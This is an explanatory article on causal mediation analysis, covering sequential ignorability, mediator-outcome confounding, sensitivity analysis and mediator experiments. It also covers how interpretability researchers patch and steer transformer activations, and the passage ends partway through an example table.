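# Mediator–Outcome Confounding: Sequential Ignorability and Direct Intervention on Neural Network Activations

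## Mediation, and the parts of a neural network that are treated as mediators

Mediation analysis is a branch of causal inference that estimates how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through a particular intermediate variable, and how much takes other routes. Psychologists, epidemiologists and political scientists have long used it to study people. More recently, researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have adopted its definitions, with the network's internal values as the intermediate variables. Unlike psychologists, who can rarely set a person's state of mind to a chosen level, researchers with access to a network's internals can overwrite one of its values and run the same input again.

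### A job-training example

The Job Search Intervention Study (JOBS II) was a randomised trial of workshops for unemployed people. Liang and Wu (2025) reanalysed 899 of its participants in *Nonparametric Bounds in Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*. The trial's researchers had invited 600 of them, chosen at random, to workshops on job-search skills and coping with setbacks, and had given the other 299 only a booklet of brief advice. According to Keele, Tingley and Yamamoto (2015), in *Identifying Mechanisms Behind Policy Interventions via Causal Mediation Analysis*, the original analysts expected the workshops to raise employment by making people more confident in their ability to look for work. But the workshops could also have helped in other ways, such as by teaching technical job-search skills.

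In this example the workshop is the **treatment**, confidence is the **mediator** and employment is the **outcome**. (In fact 228 of the 600 never attended a session. The discussion below ignores this complication and supposes that everyone invited went.)

A **mediator–outcome confounder** is a variable that affects both confidence and employment, which makes them correlated even if neither causes the other. Depression is a plausible example, because a depressed job seeker may feel less confident and also find work less often. The trial's researchers measured depression before the workshops began, and *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search*, a paper on the same trial, ranks it as the most important of the baseline measurements. There may be other confounders that nobody measured. Inviting people at random makes the invited and uninvited groups alike on average, but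 it does not remove these confounders, because confidence itself was not assigned at random.

The researcher largely decides what counts as a mediator. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, require only that it come after the treatment and before the outcome, and leave the rest to the scientific theory in question. In their flu vaccine example, a virologist would treat antibodies as the mediator, while a social scientist might treat the consent form as the mediator, since parents who read about the risks may skip the child's second dose.

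### Potential outcomes and the effects defined from them

The standard notation describes what would happen to one person under different conditions. The treatment *t* is 1 if she attends the workshops and 0 if she does not. *M(t)* is the confidence she would have under treatment *t*, and *Y(t, m)* is the outcome she would have under treatment *t* if her confidence were at level *m*. These are **potential outcomes**. If confidence has two levels, high and low, each person has four values of *Y(t, m)*, and a researcher observes only one.

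Mediation analysis also needs a nested quantity, *Y(t, M(t′))*, which is the outcome under treatment *t* with the mediator at the value it would take under treatment *t′*. When *t* and *t′* are the same, this is the outcome for a person who gets treatment *t*. When they differ, as in *Y(1, M(0))*, it is the outcome for someone who attends the workshops but has only the confidence she would have had without them. Nobody can observe this second kind of outcome, and Imai and colleagues report that some statisticians are uneasy about drawing inferences about it at all. They also point out that writing the outcome this way assumes it depends on the mediator's value and not on how the mediator came to have that value. Under this assumption, a given amount of confidence helps a job search equally whether it came from a workshop or a flattering friend.

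As a made-up example, suppose that the workshops raise the share of confident people from 40% to 80%. Suppose also that the employment rate without a workshop is 46% for people with low confidence and 56% for people with high confidence, and that with a workshop these rates are 50% and 65%. If nothing confounds confidence and employment, the average of each nested quantity is a weighted average of these rates. The average of *Y(1, M(0))*, for example, is 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 50% = 56%.

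| Effect | Definition | In the example (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | *Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))* | 62 − 50 = 12 |
| Natural direct | *Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))* | 56 − 50 = 6 |
| Natural indirect | *Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))* | 54 − 50 = 4 |
| Controlled direct, at level *m* | *Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)* | 4 at low confidence, 9 at high |

The natural direct effect is the effect the workshops would have if each person's confidence stayed at the level it would have had without them. The natural indirect effect is the effect the change in confidence would have by itself, without the workshops. The controlled direct effect is the effect the workshops would have if everyone's confidence were set to the same level, chosen by the researcher. All of these grew out of the question of what a cause would do if the mediator "remained unchanged". *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*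 (2015) traces the three notions of direct effect now in use, which differ in what counts as "unchanged", to early papers by Robins, an epidemiologist and statistician.

There is no controlled indirect effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) explains that a researcher can block the route through the mediator by holding the mediator constant, but the direct route has no variable to hold constant.

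In the example, the direct effect of 6 points and the indirect effect of 4 do not add up to the total of 12. The missing 2 points come from an **interaction**, because confidence adds 15 points for people who attended the workshop and only 10 for people who did not. The indirect effect therefore depends on which treatment value is held fixed, and authors differ on this. Pearl fixes the treatment at its reference value, here no workshop, as the table does. Imai and colleagues define an indirect effect for each treatment value. With the workshop in place, it is *Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))*, or 62 − 56 = 6 points, which does add to the natural direct effect to give 12. Robins calls the version without the workshop the "pure" indirect effect and the version with it the "total" indirect effect. If there is no interaction, the two are equal.

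When the treatment and mediator interact strongly, the choice of convention can change the indirect effect from none of the total effect to all of it. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if he gets a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on him is zero, because he would take no aspirin without the drug, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing for his disease, the indirect effect is zero under Pearl's convention, even though he recovers with the drug and not without it. Under the other convention, the indirect effect is the entire effect. A finding that a mediator carries "none" of an effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used.

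### What a transformer is made of

Most current language models are **transformers**. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a series of layers, then converts the result into a probability for every token that could come next. The numbers it computes along the way are its **activations**, which depend on the input. The weights, which determine how each layer computes its output, are fixed after training.

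A layer typically has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. The attention block contains several **attention heads**, which carry information from one token position to another. For example, a head might bring information about an earlier noun to the position of a later pronoun. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. Interpretability researchers often call any single coordinate of an activation vector a "neuron".

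Heads and MLPs add their output to the vector they receive rather than replacing it. The running total at each position is the **residual stream**. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research organised by type of mediator, describes it as a passive channel of communication between the network's parts.

Information about the prompt can bypass any one head through the residual stream, so most heads have a direct route around them, much as the workshops may help without changing confidence. A complete layer has no such bypass. Mueller and colleagues note that replacing a full layer's output (in a transformer, the vectors at every token position) with what it would have been on a second prompt gives the same final output as running the network on the second prompt. For any behaviour, the indirect effect through the full layer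 therefore equals the total effect, and the direct effect is zero. This result is correct, but it does not show where in the layer the relevant information is.

### Prompt, activation and output score

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied Pearl's definitions to gender bias in GPT-2 and several other models. In one of their prompts, "The nurse said that", the treatment changes "nurse" to "man". The mediator is a neuron or an attention head, and the outcome is the probability that the next word is "he" divided by the probability that it is "she".

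For the "nurse" prompt, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a score of about 0.14. For "man", it gave 31.5% and 2.4%, a score of about 13.1. Vig and colleagues report effects as proportional changes rather than differences, so the total effect is 13.1 divided by 0.14, minus 1, or about 92.6. To get the natural indirect effect of one neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man", and recomputed the score. This kind of substitution is now widely called **activation patching**. For the natural direct effect, they did the reverse, with "man" in the prompt and the neuron at its "nurse" value. Both definitions follow Pearl's convention, with "nurse" as the reference.

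In a neural network, a researcher can compute the hybrid that no one can observe in a job seeker. The unit of study is a prompt, and, as Vig and colleagues stress, she can record what the model does with the same prompt under as many interventions as she likes. With people, she would have to test the same group twice under conditions that exclude each other. These interventions can also narrow an effect to a few components. In the smallest GPT-2, on a set of sentences about nurses, farmers and other workers, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as large an effect as changing all of them.

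In interpretability papers, "indirect effect" often has a looser meaning than in Pearl's work. Under the definition in Mueller and colleagues, the researcher can set the mediator to its value under another prompt, to zero, to an average over many inputs, or to its own value plus random noise. Only the first of these gives a natural indirect effect. Setting a neuron to zero shows whether the output depends on that neuron, but not how much of the effect of changing "nurse" to "man" passes through it.

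### Raw units, probe readings and feature directions

Mueller and colleagues sort mediators mainly into those that line up with the network's own coordinates (layers, heads and neurons) and those that don't (arbitrary directions in activation space). For questions about confounding, it helps to divide the second group further by what the researcher does with the direction, which gives three kinds of mediator.

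**Raw units** are variables that the network computes, such as a neuron, a head's output or a whole layer's activation vector. Their great advantage is that they are certain to be part of the model. They are also finite in number, so a researcher can test every one, but they are hard to interpret. If a neuron responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, an effect that passes through it can't be attributed to any one of these concepts.

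**Concepts read by a probe** are closer to what people usually want to know about, such as whether the network represents the subject of a sentence as female or a statement as true. A **probe** is a classifier or regression trained to predict the concept from the activations. A linear probe summarizes many raw units by taking a weighted sum of their activations. The learned weights are part of the probe rather than the model, and the network never computes this sum, at least not as a separate variable. Vig and colleagues also note that a probe may pick up information in the activations that the model does not use.

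**Feature directions** are learned vectors in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept. The weights of a linear probe can supply one. Researchers use a probe to read a value from the activations, but they use a feature direction to change the activations, usually by adding a multiple of the vector, a technique known as **steering**. Researchers have, for example, amplified a direction that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Feature directions are often easier to interpret than neurons, but there are infinitely many possible directions, so finding one that represents a given concept takes training data or an optimisation procedure. Mueller and colleagues warn that the result may be less faithful to the original model than a raw unit is.

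Social scientists who want to estimate an indirect effect normally have to assume **sequential ignorability**, which means that the treatment is as good as random given the measured covariates, and the mediator is as good as random given those covariates and the treatment. Liang and Wu call requirements of this kind "stringent, untestable, and often fragile in practice". A researcher working on a neural network can set the mediator herself, so she doesn't have to rely on variation that may have coincided with other changes. Whether this replaces the assumption may depend on which of the three kinds of mediator she sets. Setting a neuron to 0.7 is a single, well-defined change to the network. It is less clear how to set a probe's reading for "female" to 0.7, because the reading is a sum over many coordinates and the instruction doesn't specify which of them to change.

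## Sequential ignorability and the bias it is meant to exclude

### The two parts of the assumption

Nobody can observe *Y(1, M(0))*, so a researcher who wants to estimate its average must use some people's outcomes to infer what would have happened to others. Sequential ignorability is an assumption about when this inference is valid.

Let *T*, *M* and *Y* be the treatment, mediator and outcome that she records for a person, and let *X* be covariates that she measured before the treatment, such as age or depression. Imai and colleagues write the assumption as two conditions:

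1. *{Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X = x*
2. *Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X = x*

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the terms after the bar define the group of people within which the independence must hold. Both conditions must hold for all treatment values *t* and *t′*, every mediator level *m* and every set of covariate values *x*.

The first condition is that, among people with the same covariates, the treatment a person gets must be unrelated to how confident she would be, and how she would fare, under either treatment. Drawing lots for workshop places guarantees this.

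The second condition concerns the mediator. Among people who attended the workshops and have the same covariates, the confident and the unconfident would have to find work at the same rate if they all had the same level of confidence. The condition fails if the confident group is also healthier, better connected or more cheerful in ways that help people find jobs and that the covariates miss. Because *t′* can differ from *t*, the condition also applies to the confidence people have with the workshop and the employment they would have had without it, which nobody can observe together.

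Imai and colleagues add an overlap condition, which requires *Pr(T = t | X = x)* and *Pr(M(t) = m | T = t, X = x)* to be greater than zero (for a continuous mediator, the second is a density). Every kind of person must have some chance of each treatment and, under each treatment, of each level of the mediator. If no severely depressed person ever left a workshop confident, the data would contain no examples of how such a person fares.

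Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis*, adopt the assumption but report that Robins and Richardson object to calling it "sequential ignorability" because the term already had another meaning. Under the older version, researchers may also adjust for confounders that arise after the treatment, which the version of Imai and colleagues does not allow.

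### From the assumption to an estimate

Under these conditions, Imai and colleagues prove that the average of the nested quantity is something a researcher can calculate from her data. For a mediator and covariates with a limited number of values, the result is:

*E[Y(t, M(t′))] = Σₓ Σₘ E[Y | M = m, T = t, X = x] · Pr(M = m | T = t′, X = x) · Pr(X = x)*

Here *E* stands for an average and Σ for a sum. The researcher takes the average outcome of people with treatment *t*, mediator level *m* and covariates *x*. She weights it by how common that mediator level is among people with the same covariates who got treatment *t′*, and then averages over the covariates. The 56% in the earlier example came from this formula without covariates. We took the employment rate at each confidence level among people who attended and weighted it by how common that level was among people who did not.

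The theorem is "nonparametric", meaning it does not require the relationships between variables to be linear or have any other particular shape. When the treatment and mediator each have two values, the theorem also reduces the indirect effect to a product. For example, the earlier indirect effect of 4 points is the workshop's effect on confidence (0.4) times the effect of confidence on employment without a workshop (10 points).

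The proof works within a group of people who share the same covariates, so *X* can be left out of the notation. It starts from the average of *Y(t, M(t′))* and changes the expression a little at a time:

1. Sort people by the mediator value they would have under *t′*. The average becomes *Σₘ E[Y(t, m) | M(t′) = m] · Pr(M(t′) = m)*. This is arithmetic and needs no assumption.
2. Look only at people who actually got *t′*, so that the outcome term becomes *E[Y(t, m) | M(t′) = m, T = t′]*. The first condition permits this, because the treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes and mediators taken together.
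3. Drop *M(t′) = m* from the outcome term, leaving *E[Y(t, m) | T = t′]*. The second condition permits this, because people with different mediator values have the same potential outcomes on average.
4. Replace *T = t′* with *T = t* in the outcome term, and take the mediator's distribution from the people who got *t′*. The first condition permits both changes.
5. Look only at those whose mediator is actually at *m*, which gives *E[Y(t, m) | M(t) = m, T = t]*. This uses the second condition again.
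6. Replace potential values with recorded ones. Someone who got treatment *t* and ended up at mediator level *m* has the recorded outcome *Y(t, m)*, so the outcome term is now *E[Y | M = m, T = t]* and the weight is *Pr(M = m | T = t′)*.

Random assignment of the treatment justifies the second and fourth steps. The third and fifth steps require the mediator to be as good as random, so an unmeasured mediator–outcome confounder invalidates both. Overlap guarantees that the groups in the last step contain people.

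Most applied researchers use a simpler procedure, which Baron and Kenny popularised in 1986. They regress the mediator on the treatment, then regress the outcome on both the treatment and the mediator. They multiply the treatment's coefficient in the first regression by the mediator's coefficient in the second and report the product as the indirect effect. They report the treatment's coefficient in the second regression as the direct effect. Imai and colleagues show that this interpretation is correct if sequential ignorability holds, the relationships are linear and the treatment and mediator do not interact. Without sequential ignorability, the two regressions can yield nonzero estimates for effects that do not exist.

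### A false indirect effect from a randomised treatment

Suppose that a researcher assigns *T* at random, and that the mediator and outcome come about as follows:

*M = T + U + e*

*Y = U + e′*

*U* is a confounder she has not measured, and *e* and *e′* are unrelated random noise. *U* and *e* each have variance 1. In the job-search setting, *U* could be cheerfulness, *M* confidence and *Y* hours of work. The workshop raises confidence by one unit, and cheerful people are more confident and work more hours. Neither the workshop nor confidence affects hours of work, so the true direct, indirect and total effects are all zero.

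Now she regresses *Y* on *T* and *M*. The coefficient on *M* is the covariance of *M* and *Y* among people with the same treatment, divided by the variance of *M* among those people. Within a treatment group *T* is constant, so *M* varies only because of *U + e*, and the coefficient is:

*Cov(U + e, U + e′) / Var(U + e) = Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(e)) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5*

A regression of *Y* on *T* alone gives a coefficient of zero, because *Y* does not depend on *T*. This total effect is the sum of the direct coefficient on *T* and the product of the two steps through *M*, which is 1 × 0.5, so the direct coefficient is −0.5.

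| | True value | Value from the regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of *T* on *M* | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of *M* on *Y* | 0 | 0.5 |
| Indirect effect | 0 | 0.5 |
| Direct effect | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total effect | 0 | 0 |

She would conclude that the workshop helps people by making them confident and harms them in some other way, and that the two effects cancel out. A larger sample would only make her more certain of this. Her estimate of the total effect would be correct, so she could not detect the error from it. The size of the error depends on how much of the variation in *M* comes from the confounder. If *U* had a variance of 3 instead of 1, the coefficient on *M* would be 0.75.

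The false direct effect arises even though the researcher assigned the workshop at random, because the analysis compares people with the same confidence. If an attendee and a non-attendee both have *M = 1*, the workshop accounts for all of the attendee's confidence, so her *U + e* is 0. The non-attendee's *U + e* is 1, and on average half of that is cheerfulness. Among equally confident people, attendees are therefore less cheerful on average than non-attendees and work fewer hours for that reason. Statisticians call this **collider bias**, in which two unrelated causes of a variable become related among people who have the same value of it.

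The first condition of sequential ignorability holds here, but the second fails because the potential outcome and the potential mediator both depend on *U*. The potential outcome *Y(t′, m)* is *U + e′* whatever the treatment and mediator, and the potential mediator *M(t)* is *t + U + e*. If the researcher had measured *U* before the treatment and included it in the regression, the coefficients on *T* and *M* would both have been zero.

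### Why randomising the treatment is not enough

The evidence for the effect of confidence comes from comparisons within each group, for instance between confident and unconfident attendees. Even an ideal randomised trial randomises only the exposure, as *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (Abécassis, Zenati and colleagues, 2025; not yet peer reviewed) points out. An experiment on mediation is therefore as open to confounding as an observational study when it estimates the mediator's effect on the outcome.

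Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, illustrate this with an experiment by Brader, Valentino and Suhay on attitudes to immigration. Participants read a news story, assigned at random, about a white or a Latino immigrant, and then reported their anxiety and their opinions. The experimenters concluded that threatening stories about Latino immigrants raised opposition to immigration by making people anxious. But a tendency to respond strongly to threats, or a conservative ideology, may affect both people's anxiety and their views on outsiders. The second condition holds only if the experimenters measured every such trait and the news story affected none of them.

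Because of that last requirement, measuring a confounder and adjusting for it is not always enough. Suppose that the workshops themselves cheer people up, and that a researcher measures their mood afterwards. Mood is then a mediator–outcome confounder that the treatment affects. Ignoring it produces the kind of bias in the example above, but even if she adjusts for it, the data cannot identify the natural effects without further assumptions. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser cite a 2005 proof of this by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl.

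The reason is that the hybrid quantity *Y(1, M(0))* involves two moods. A person's mood after attending the workshop influences whether she finds work, and the mood she would have been in without attending influences her confidence *M(0)*. The average of *Y(1, M(0))* therefore depends on how these two moods are related in the same person, and no study can record both.

Abécassis and colleagues point out that a confounder of this sort is a second mediator. A researcher can still estimate the joint effect through mood and confidence, but this does not isolate the contribution of confidence. She can identify the indirect effect if she adopts Robins's assumption that the controlled direct effect of the treatment is the same at every level of the mediator. Imai and colleagues quote a description of this assumption as "very restrictive and unrealistic". It fails in the made-up employment example,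 where the controlled direct effect was 4 points at low confidence and 9 at high.

Whether a variable causes this problem can depend on whether it affects the mediator, even if the study was not designed to test that link. The immigration experimenters also measured beliefs about the economic costs of immigration. If the news story changes anxiety and beliefs separately, researchers can analyse each as a mediator on its own. If the beliefs make people anxious, they confound the relationship between anxiety and opinion, and the indirect effect through anxiety is no longer identifiable.

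Randomising the treatment makes the first condition true, but randomising the mediator as well does not do the same for the second. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser, who credit the point to Robins and Richardson, write that the second condition "cannot similarly be enforced experimentally, even by randomization". It concerns *M(t)*, the confidence that people would have of their own accord under treatment *t*. Assigning confidence at random would create a different variable, unrelated to cheerfulness by design, and leave *M(t)* as closely tied to cheerfulness as before. The researcher therefore has to defend the condition with what she knows about the subject, and Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser consider it crucial to ask how wrong she could be.

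### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

**Sensitivity analysis** answers that question by assuming a certain amount of confounding and recalculating the effect. Imai and colleagues' method uses the two regressions above. Each has an error term, the part of the mediator or outcome that the regression does not explain. The correlation between the error terms in the true causal equations is called ρ (rho), and it is zero if sequential ignorability holds. An unmeasured trait that raises both confidence and employment makes ρ positive, and a trait that raises one and lowers the other makes it negative.

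For any value of ρ between −1 and 1, the indirect effect is:

*b · (s_Y / s_M) · [r − ρ √((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))]*

Here *b* is the effect of the treatment on the mediator. *s_M* and *s_Y* are the standard deviations of the residuals from regressing the mediator and the outcome, respectively, on the treatment alone, and *r* is the correlation between those residuals. With a randomised treatment, a researcher can estimate everything in the formula except ρ. The effect is zero exactly when ρ equals *r*, so *r* measures how much confounding it would take to account for the whole result.

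In the cheerfulness example, if *e′* also has a variance of 1, then *b* is 1, the two standard deviations are equal and *r* is 0.5. Setting ρ to 0 gives the false indirect effect of 0.5. Setting it to its true value, 0.5, gives the correct effect of zero, and setting it to 0.8 gives about −0.65. The data alone fit all three values equally well. Imai and colleagues prove that, without the second condition, the data in this linear model are compatible with every value of ρ between −1 and 1 and with an indirect effect of any size.

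They applied the method to an experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, who showed 136 students a local newscast that ended with a story about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. Of these students, 67 chosen at random saw a version that presented the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other 69 saw one that presented it as a threat to public order. The mediator was how important the students considered public order, and the outcome was their tolerance of the Klan's speeches and rallies.

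The public-order story raised concern for public order by 0.674 points and lowered tolerance by 0.540 points, though the interval for this total effect includes zero (−1.206 to 0.126). Assuming sequential ignorability and no interaction, Imai and colleagues estimate an indirect effect of −0.510 (95% confidence interval −0.969 to −0.051). On these estimates, concern for public order accounts for nearly all of the total effect.

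The estimated indirect effect remains negative unless ρ is below −0.68. A confounder could produce that value if, for example, it explained 68% of the unexplained variation in both the mediator and the outcome and pushed them in opposite directions. The margin is smaller after accounting for sampling error, since the confidence interval starts to include zero at a ρ of −0.49. Imai and colleagues worried most about confounding by political ideology, because conservatives tend to care more about public order and are in some cases more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. Such a confounder would make ρ positive, so the true indirect effect would be more negative than the estimate.

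Much of the reassurance this seems to offer comes from assuming that the relationships are linear. In an appendix, Imai and colleagues repeat the analysis without that assumption, after reducing each measurement to two categories. They classify people by what their outcome would be under each combination of treatment and mediator. Sequential ignorability requires that, within each treatment group, each of these types be equally common among people with high and low values of the mediator. The sensitivity parameter is the largest difference in any type's share between the high and low groups that the researcher allows. The sign of the indirect effect becomes uncertain once this parameter reaches about 0.02, or two percentage points (0.019 with the public-order story and 0.022 with the free-speech story).

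The two analyses measure confounding on different scales, so their thresholds are not directly comparable. Still, the same experiment looks robust in one and fragile in the other. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that a significant part of the apparent evidence could come from the linear equations. Their method with ρ also covers only confounders that precede the treatment, so it does not help with a variable like mood after the workshop.

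### Tests of the "untestable" condition

Imai and colleagues note in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* that methodologists often call assumptions like sequential ignorability "irrefutable" because no observable information can disprove them. This is true when a researcher has only the treatment, mediator, outcome and covariates and makes no further assumptions. Two recent papers use additional assumptions or data to test sequential ignorability.

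Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2024), in *Testing Identification in Mediation and Dynamic Treatment Models*, use **instruments**. An instrument for the mediator is a variable that is associated with the mediator, has no other route to the outcome and shares no unmeasured causes with it. The test needs one suspected instrument for the treatment and another for the mediator. It then checks three things:

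- Among people with the same treatment and covariates, the treatment's instrument should not predict the outcome.
- In the same groups, it should not predict the mediator.
- Among people with the same treatment, mediator and covariates, the mediator's instrument should not predict the outcome.

The third check is the one that can detect mediator–outcome confounding, and it relies on the same collider bias that misled the researcher above. Suppose some people in the cheerfulness example also receive encouraging phone calls, *Z*, so that *M = T + U + e + Z*. If two people have the same treatment and the same confidence, the one who got more encouragement must have a lower *U + e*. On average, she is therefore less cheerful and works 0.5 fewer hours for each extra unit of *Z*. If cheerfulness had no effect on work, *Z* would not predict hours of work among people with the same treatment and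 confidence.

To draw conclusions from these checks, a researcher needs to assume that the outcome does not affect the mediator and that the mediator does not affect the treatment. She also needs instruments that are associated with the treatment and the mediator, which the data can confirm. Finally, she needs to assume **faithfulness**, which means that causally connected variables are also statistically related, so that no two influences cancel exactly. A failed check may mean confounding or a bad instrument. Even if all three checks succeed, the natural effects still depend on the link between outcomes under one treatment and mediators under the other, which Huber and colleagues agree cannot be tested.

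They apply the test to job programmes in Slovakia, using the local availability of each programme as the instrument. They found no violation for a graduate work placement followed by subsidised employment. The mediator here is a second programme, which an employment office can offer or withhold, so suitable instruments are easier to find than they would be for a state of mind.

*Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs, 2026) presents a test that needs no separate instruments. It checks whether the treatment still predicts the outcome among people with the same mediator and covariates. Suppose the treatment is random given the covariates and affects the mediator, and causal order and faithfulness hold. Then the treatment stops predicting the outcome exactly when it has no direct effect and nothing unmeasured confounds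 the mediator and outcome. In the cheerfulness example, the coefficient of −0.5 on *T* would lead the test to correctly reject that both conditions hold, even though there is no direct effect.

The same example shows why faithfulness matters. If the workshop also had a true direct effect of 0.5, the false direct effect of −0.5 would cancel it. The coefficient on *T* would be zero, and the test would not detect that both conditions it checks are false. The researcher would still report an indirect effect of 0.5 where none exists. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but near-cancellation would be hard to detect in a sample of ordinary size.

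The test needs large samples. In simulations by Huber and colleagues with a confounder that explained 20% of the remaining variation, the test rejected in 28.2% of samples of 1,000 people and 73.6% of samples of 4,000. With no confounding and no direct effect, it wrongly rejected in about 5% of samples, as intended.

They also applied the test to two randomised experiments, and it rejected in both. The first was a trial in rural Pakistan, where therapy for depressed mothers increased their control over money seven years later. The proposed mediators were a grandmother living in the home and a better relationship with the husband. With both mediators included, the test rejected (p = 0.013), while an earlier test by Kwon and Roth, which checks only for direct effects and allows for confounding, did not (p = 0.654). Confounding would explain this difference, but so would a direct effect that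 the earlier test lacked the power to detect.

In the second experiment, researchers told married men in Saudi Arabia how many of their peers supported women working outside the home. The mediator was whether a man signed his wife up for a job-matching service, and the outcome was whether she later applied for jobs outside the home. Both tests rejected (p = 0.004 and p = 0.020), so there is probably a direct effect, and the new test cannot show whether there is also confounding. This limitation is serious because researchers in most mediation studies expect some of the effect to bypass the mediator. If the job-search workshops also taught technical skills, the test would probably reject whether or not anything confounded confidence and employment.

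## Why manipulating the mediator does not settle the matter in people

A researcher could remove the confounding between confidence and employment by assigning confidence at random. One experiment would randomise the workshops and measure confidence, and a second would randomise confidence and measure employment. Neither experiment is confounded, and together they cover both steps from workshop to job. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, call this "causal chain" strategy popular but explain that it generally fails to identify the indirect effect.

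### Three threats to experiments on a mediator

Bullock, Green and Ha described three threats to such experiments in a 2010 paper, *Yes, but What's the Mechanism? (Don't Expect an Easy Answer)*. Bullock and Green raised similar objections in the published discussion of Imai and colleagues' paper.

One threat is that the manipulation may change other mediators as well. Social scientists often study beliefs and feelings, and it is hard to change one without changing others. In the immigration experiment, for example, the experimenters could make people anxious by asking them to write about a frightening event in their lives. But a participant might infer from this task that the study is about the bad side of immigration, and her opinion might change for that reason. Similarly, praise that makes job seekers confident may also cheer them up.

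Another threat is that a manipulation usually nudges the mediator rather than setting it, so only some people respond. The experiment then measures the effect of confidence on those people, known as **compliers**. A different nudge might affect different people, so two sound experiments on the same mediator could disagree. Some people may even respond in the opposite direction, since writing about a fear can calm the writer. Carlo Berzuini, another discussant, doubted that being a complier is a stable trait, because someone who responds to a nudge today may not respond tomorrow.

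The remaining threat is that the effects differ from person to person. These differences can mislead a researcher even if her manipulation is perfect and changes the mediator in everyone.

Bullock, Green and Ha recommend a programme of experiments designed around these problems, since no single study is likely to solve them. Researchers might measure several mediators to see which ones a manipulation changes, try different manipulations of the same mediator, and repeat the experiments within groups of people who are likely to respond alike. In their later comment, Bullock and Green advise researchers to estimate the treatment's effect on the mediator and the mediator's effect on the outcome, and to put off estimating the indirect effect until they know much more about both.

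### Two average effects of zero and an indirect effect of one

Suppose that half of all job seekers are timid. The workshop raises their confidence by one unit, and each unit of confidence adds one hour to their working week. The other half are overconfident. The workshop lowers their confidence by one unit by showing them how hard the job market is. Each unit of confidence they lose adds one hour to their working week, because they stop holding out for jobs they won't get.

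| | Timid half | Overconfident half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of workshop on confidence | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Effect of confidence on hours | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Indirect effect (product of the two) | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The first experiment would show that the workshop has no average effect on confidence, and the second that confidence has no average effect on hours. Both results would be correct, yet everyone who attends works an extra hour because the workshop changed their confidence.

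The mistake is to multiply the averages when the indirect effect is an average of products. If *a* is a person's first effect and *b* her second, then:

*E[ab] = E[a] · E[b] + Cov(a, b)*

Here the product of the averages is 0 × 0 = 0, and the covariance is 1. Two separate experiments give no information about the covariance, because neither measures both effects in the same person. Multiplying the average effects can even give the wrong sign. If *a* is 3 and *b* is −1 for half the population, and *a* is −1 and *b* is 3 for the other half, both average effects are +1 and their product is +1, but the average indirect effect is −3.

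Sequential ignorability would rule out these cases, because it requires a person's confidence after a workshop to be unrelated to how confidence affects her. A researcher who could tell timid people from overconfident ones beforehand could also avoid the error by running both experiments separately in each group.

### The parallel design

The two experiments above make no use of the fact that people who attend the workshop work an hour more than people who do not. The **parallel design** of Imai and colleagues does. The researcher splits her sample at random between two experiments. In the first, she randomises only the workshop and records confidence and hours. In the second, she randomises both the workshop and confidence and records hours.

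The first experiment identifies the total effect, and the second identifies the controlled direct effect at each level of confidence. If the treatment and mediator do not interact, she can subtract the direct effect from the total effect to get the indirect effect. In the timid-and-overconfident example, this gives the correct answer, 1 − 0 = 1.

The condition is that, for every person and every pair of mediator levels *m* and *m′*:

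*Y(1, m) − Y(1, m′) = Y(0, m) − Y(0, m′)*

Theis Lange, another discussant, objects that this depends on the scale of measurement. If the workshop and confidence each add two hours to a ten-hour week, and together add four, their effects do not interact when measured in hours but do when measured in percentages. Researchers can rarely tell from their knowledge of the subject which scale is right.

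Psychologists use similar logic when they "block" a mediator. *Why are the Relatively Deprived Reluctant to Improve Themselves?* describes an experiment in which participants feel either more or less deprived than others. Some are also led to believe that their chances of moving up economically are high or low, while the rest form their own view. If these perceptions are the mediator, holding them fixed should shrink the effect of deprivation on self-improvement.

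However, the effect shrinks by the size of the indirect effect only if the treatment and mediator do not interact. In the earlier employment example, the workshop's total effect was 12 points. Setting everyone's confidence to high would reduce it to 9, and setting it to low would reduce it to 4. These are reductions of 3 and 8 points, but the natural indirect effect was 4 or 6, depending on the convention.

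That interaction would at least show up in the data. Imai and colleagues also construct a population in which the interaction cancels out on average but is present in every person. Applied to job seekers, it has two equal halves:

| | Confidence without workshop | Confidence with workshop | Finds work without workshop | Finds work with workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | Low | High | Only if confidence is low | Only if confidence is high |
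| Second half | High | Low | Only if confidence is high | Only if confidence is low |

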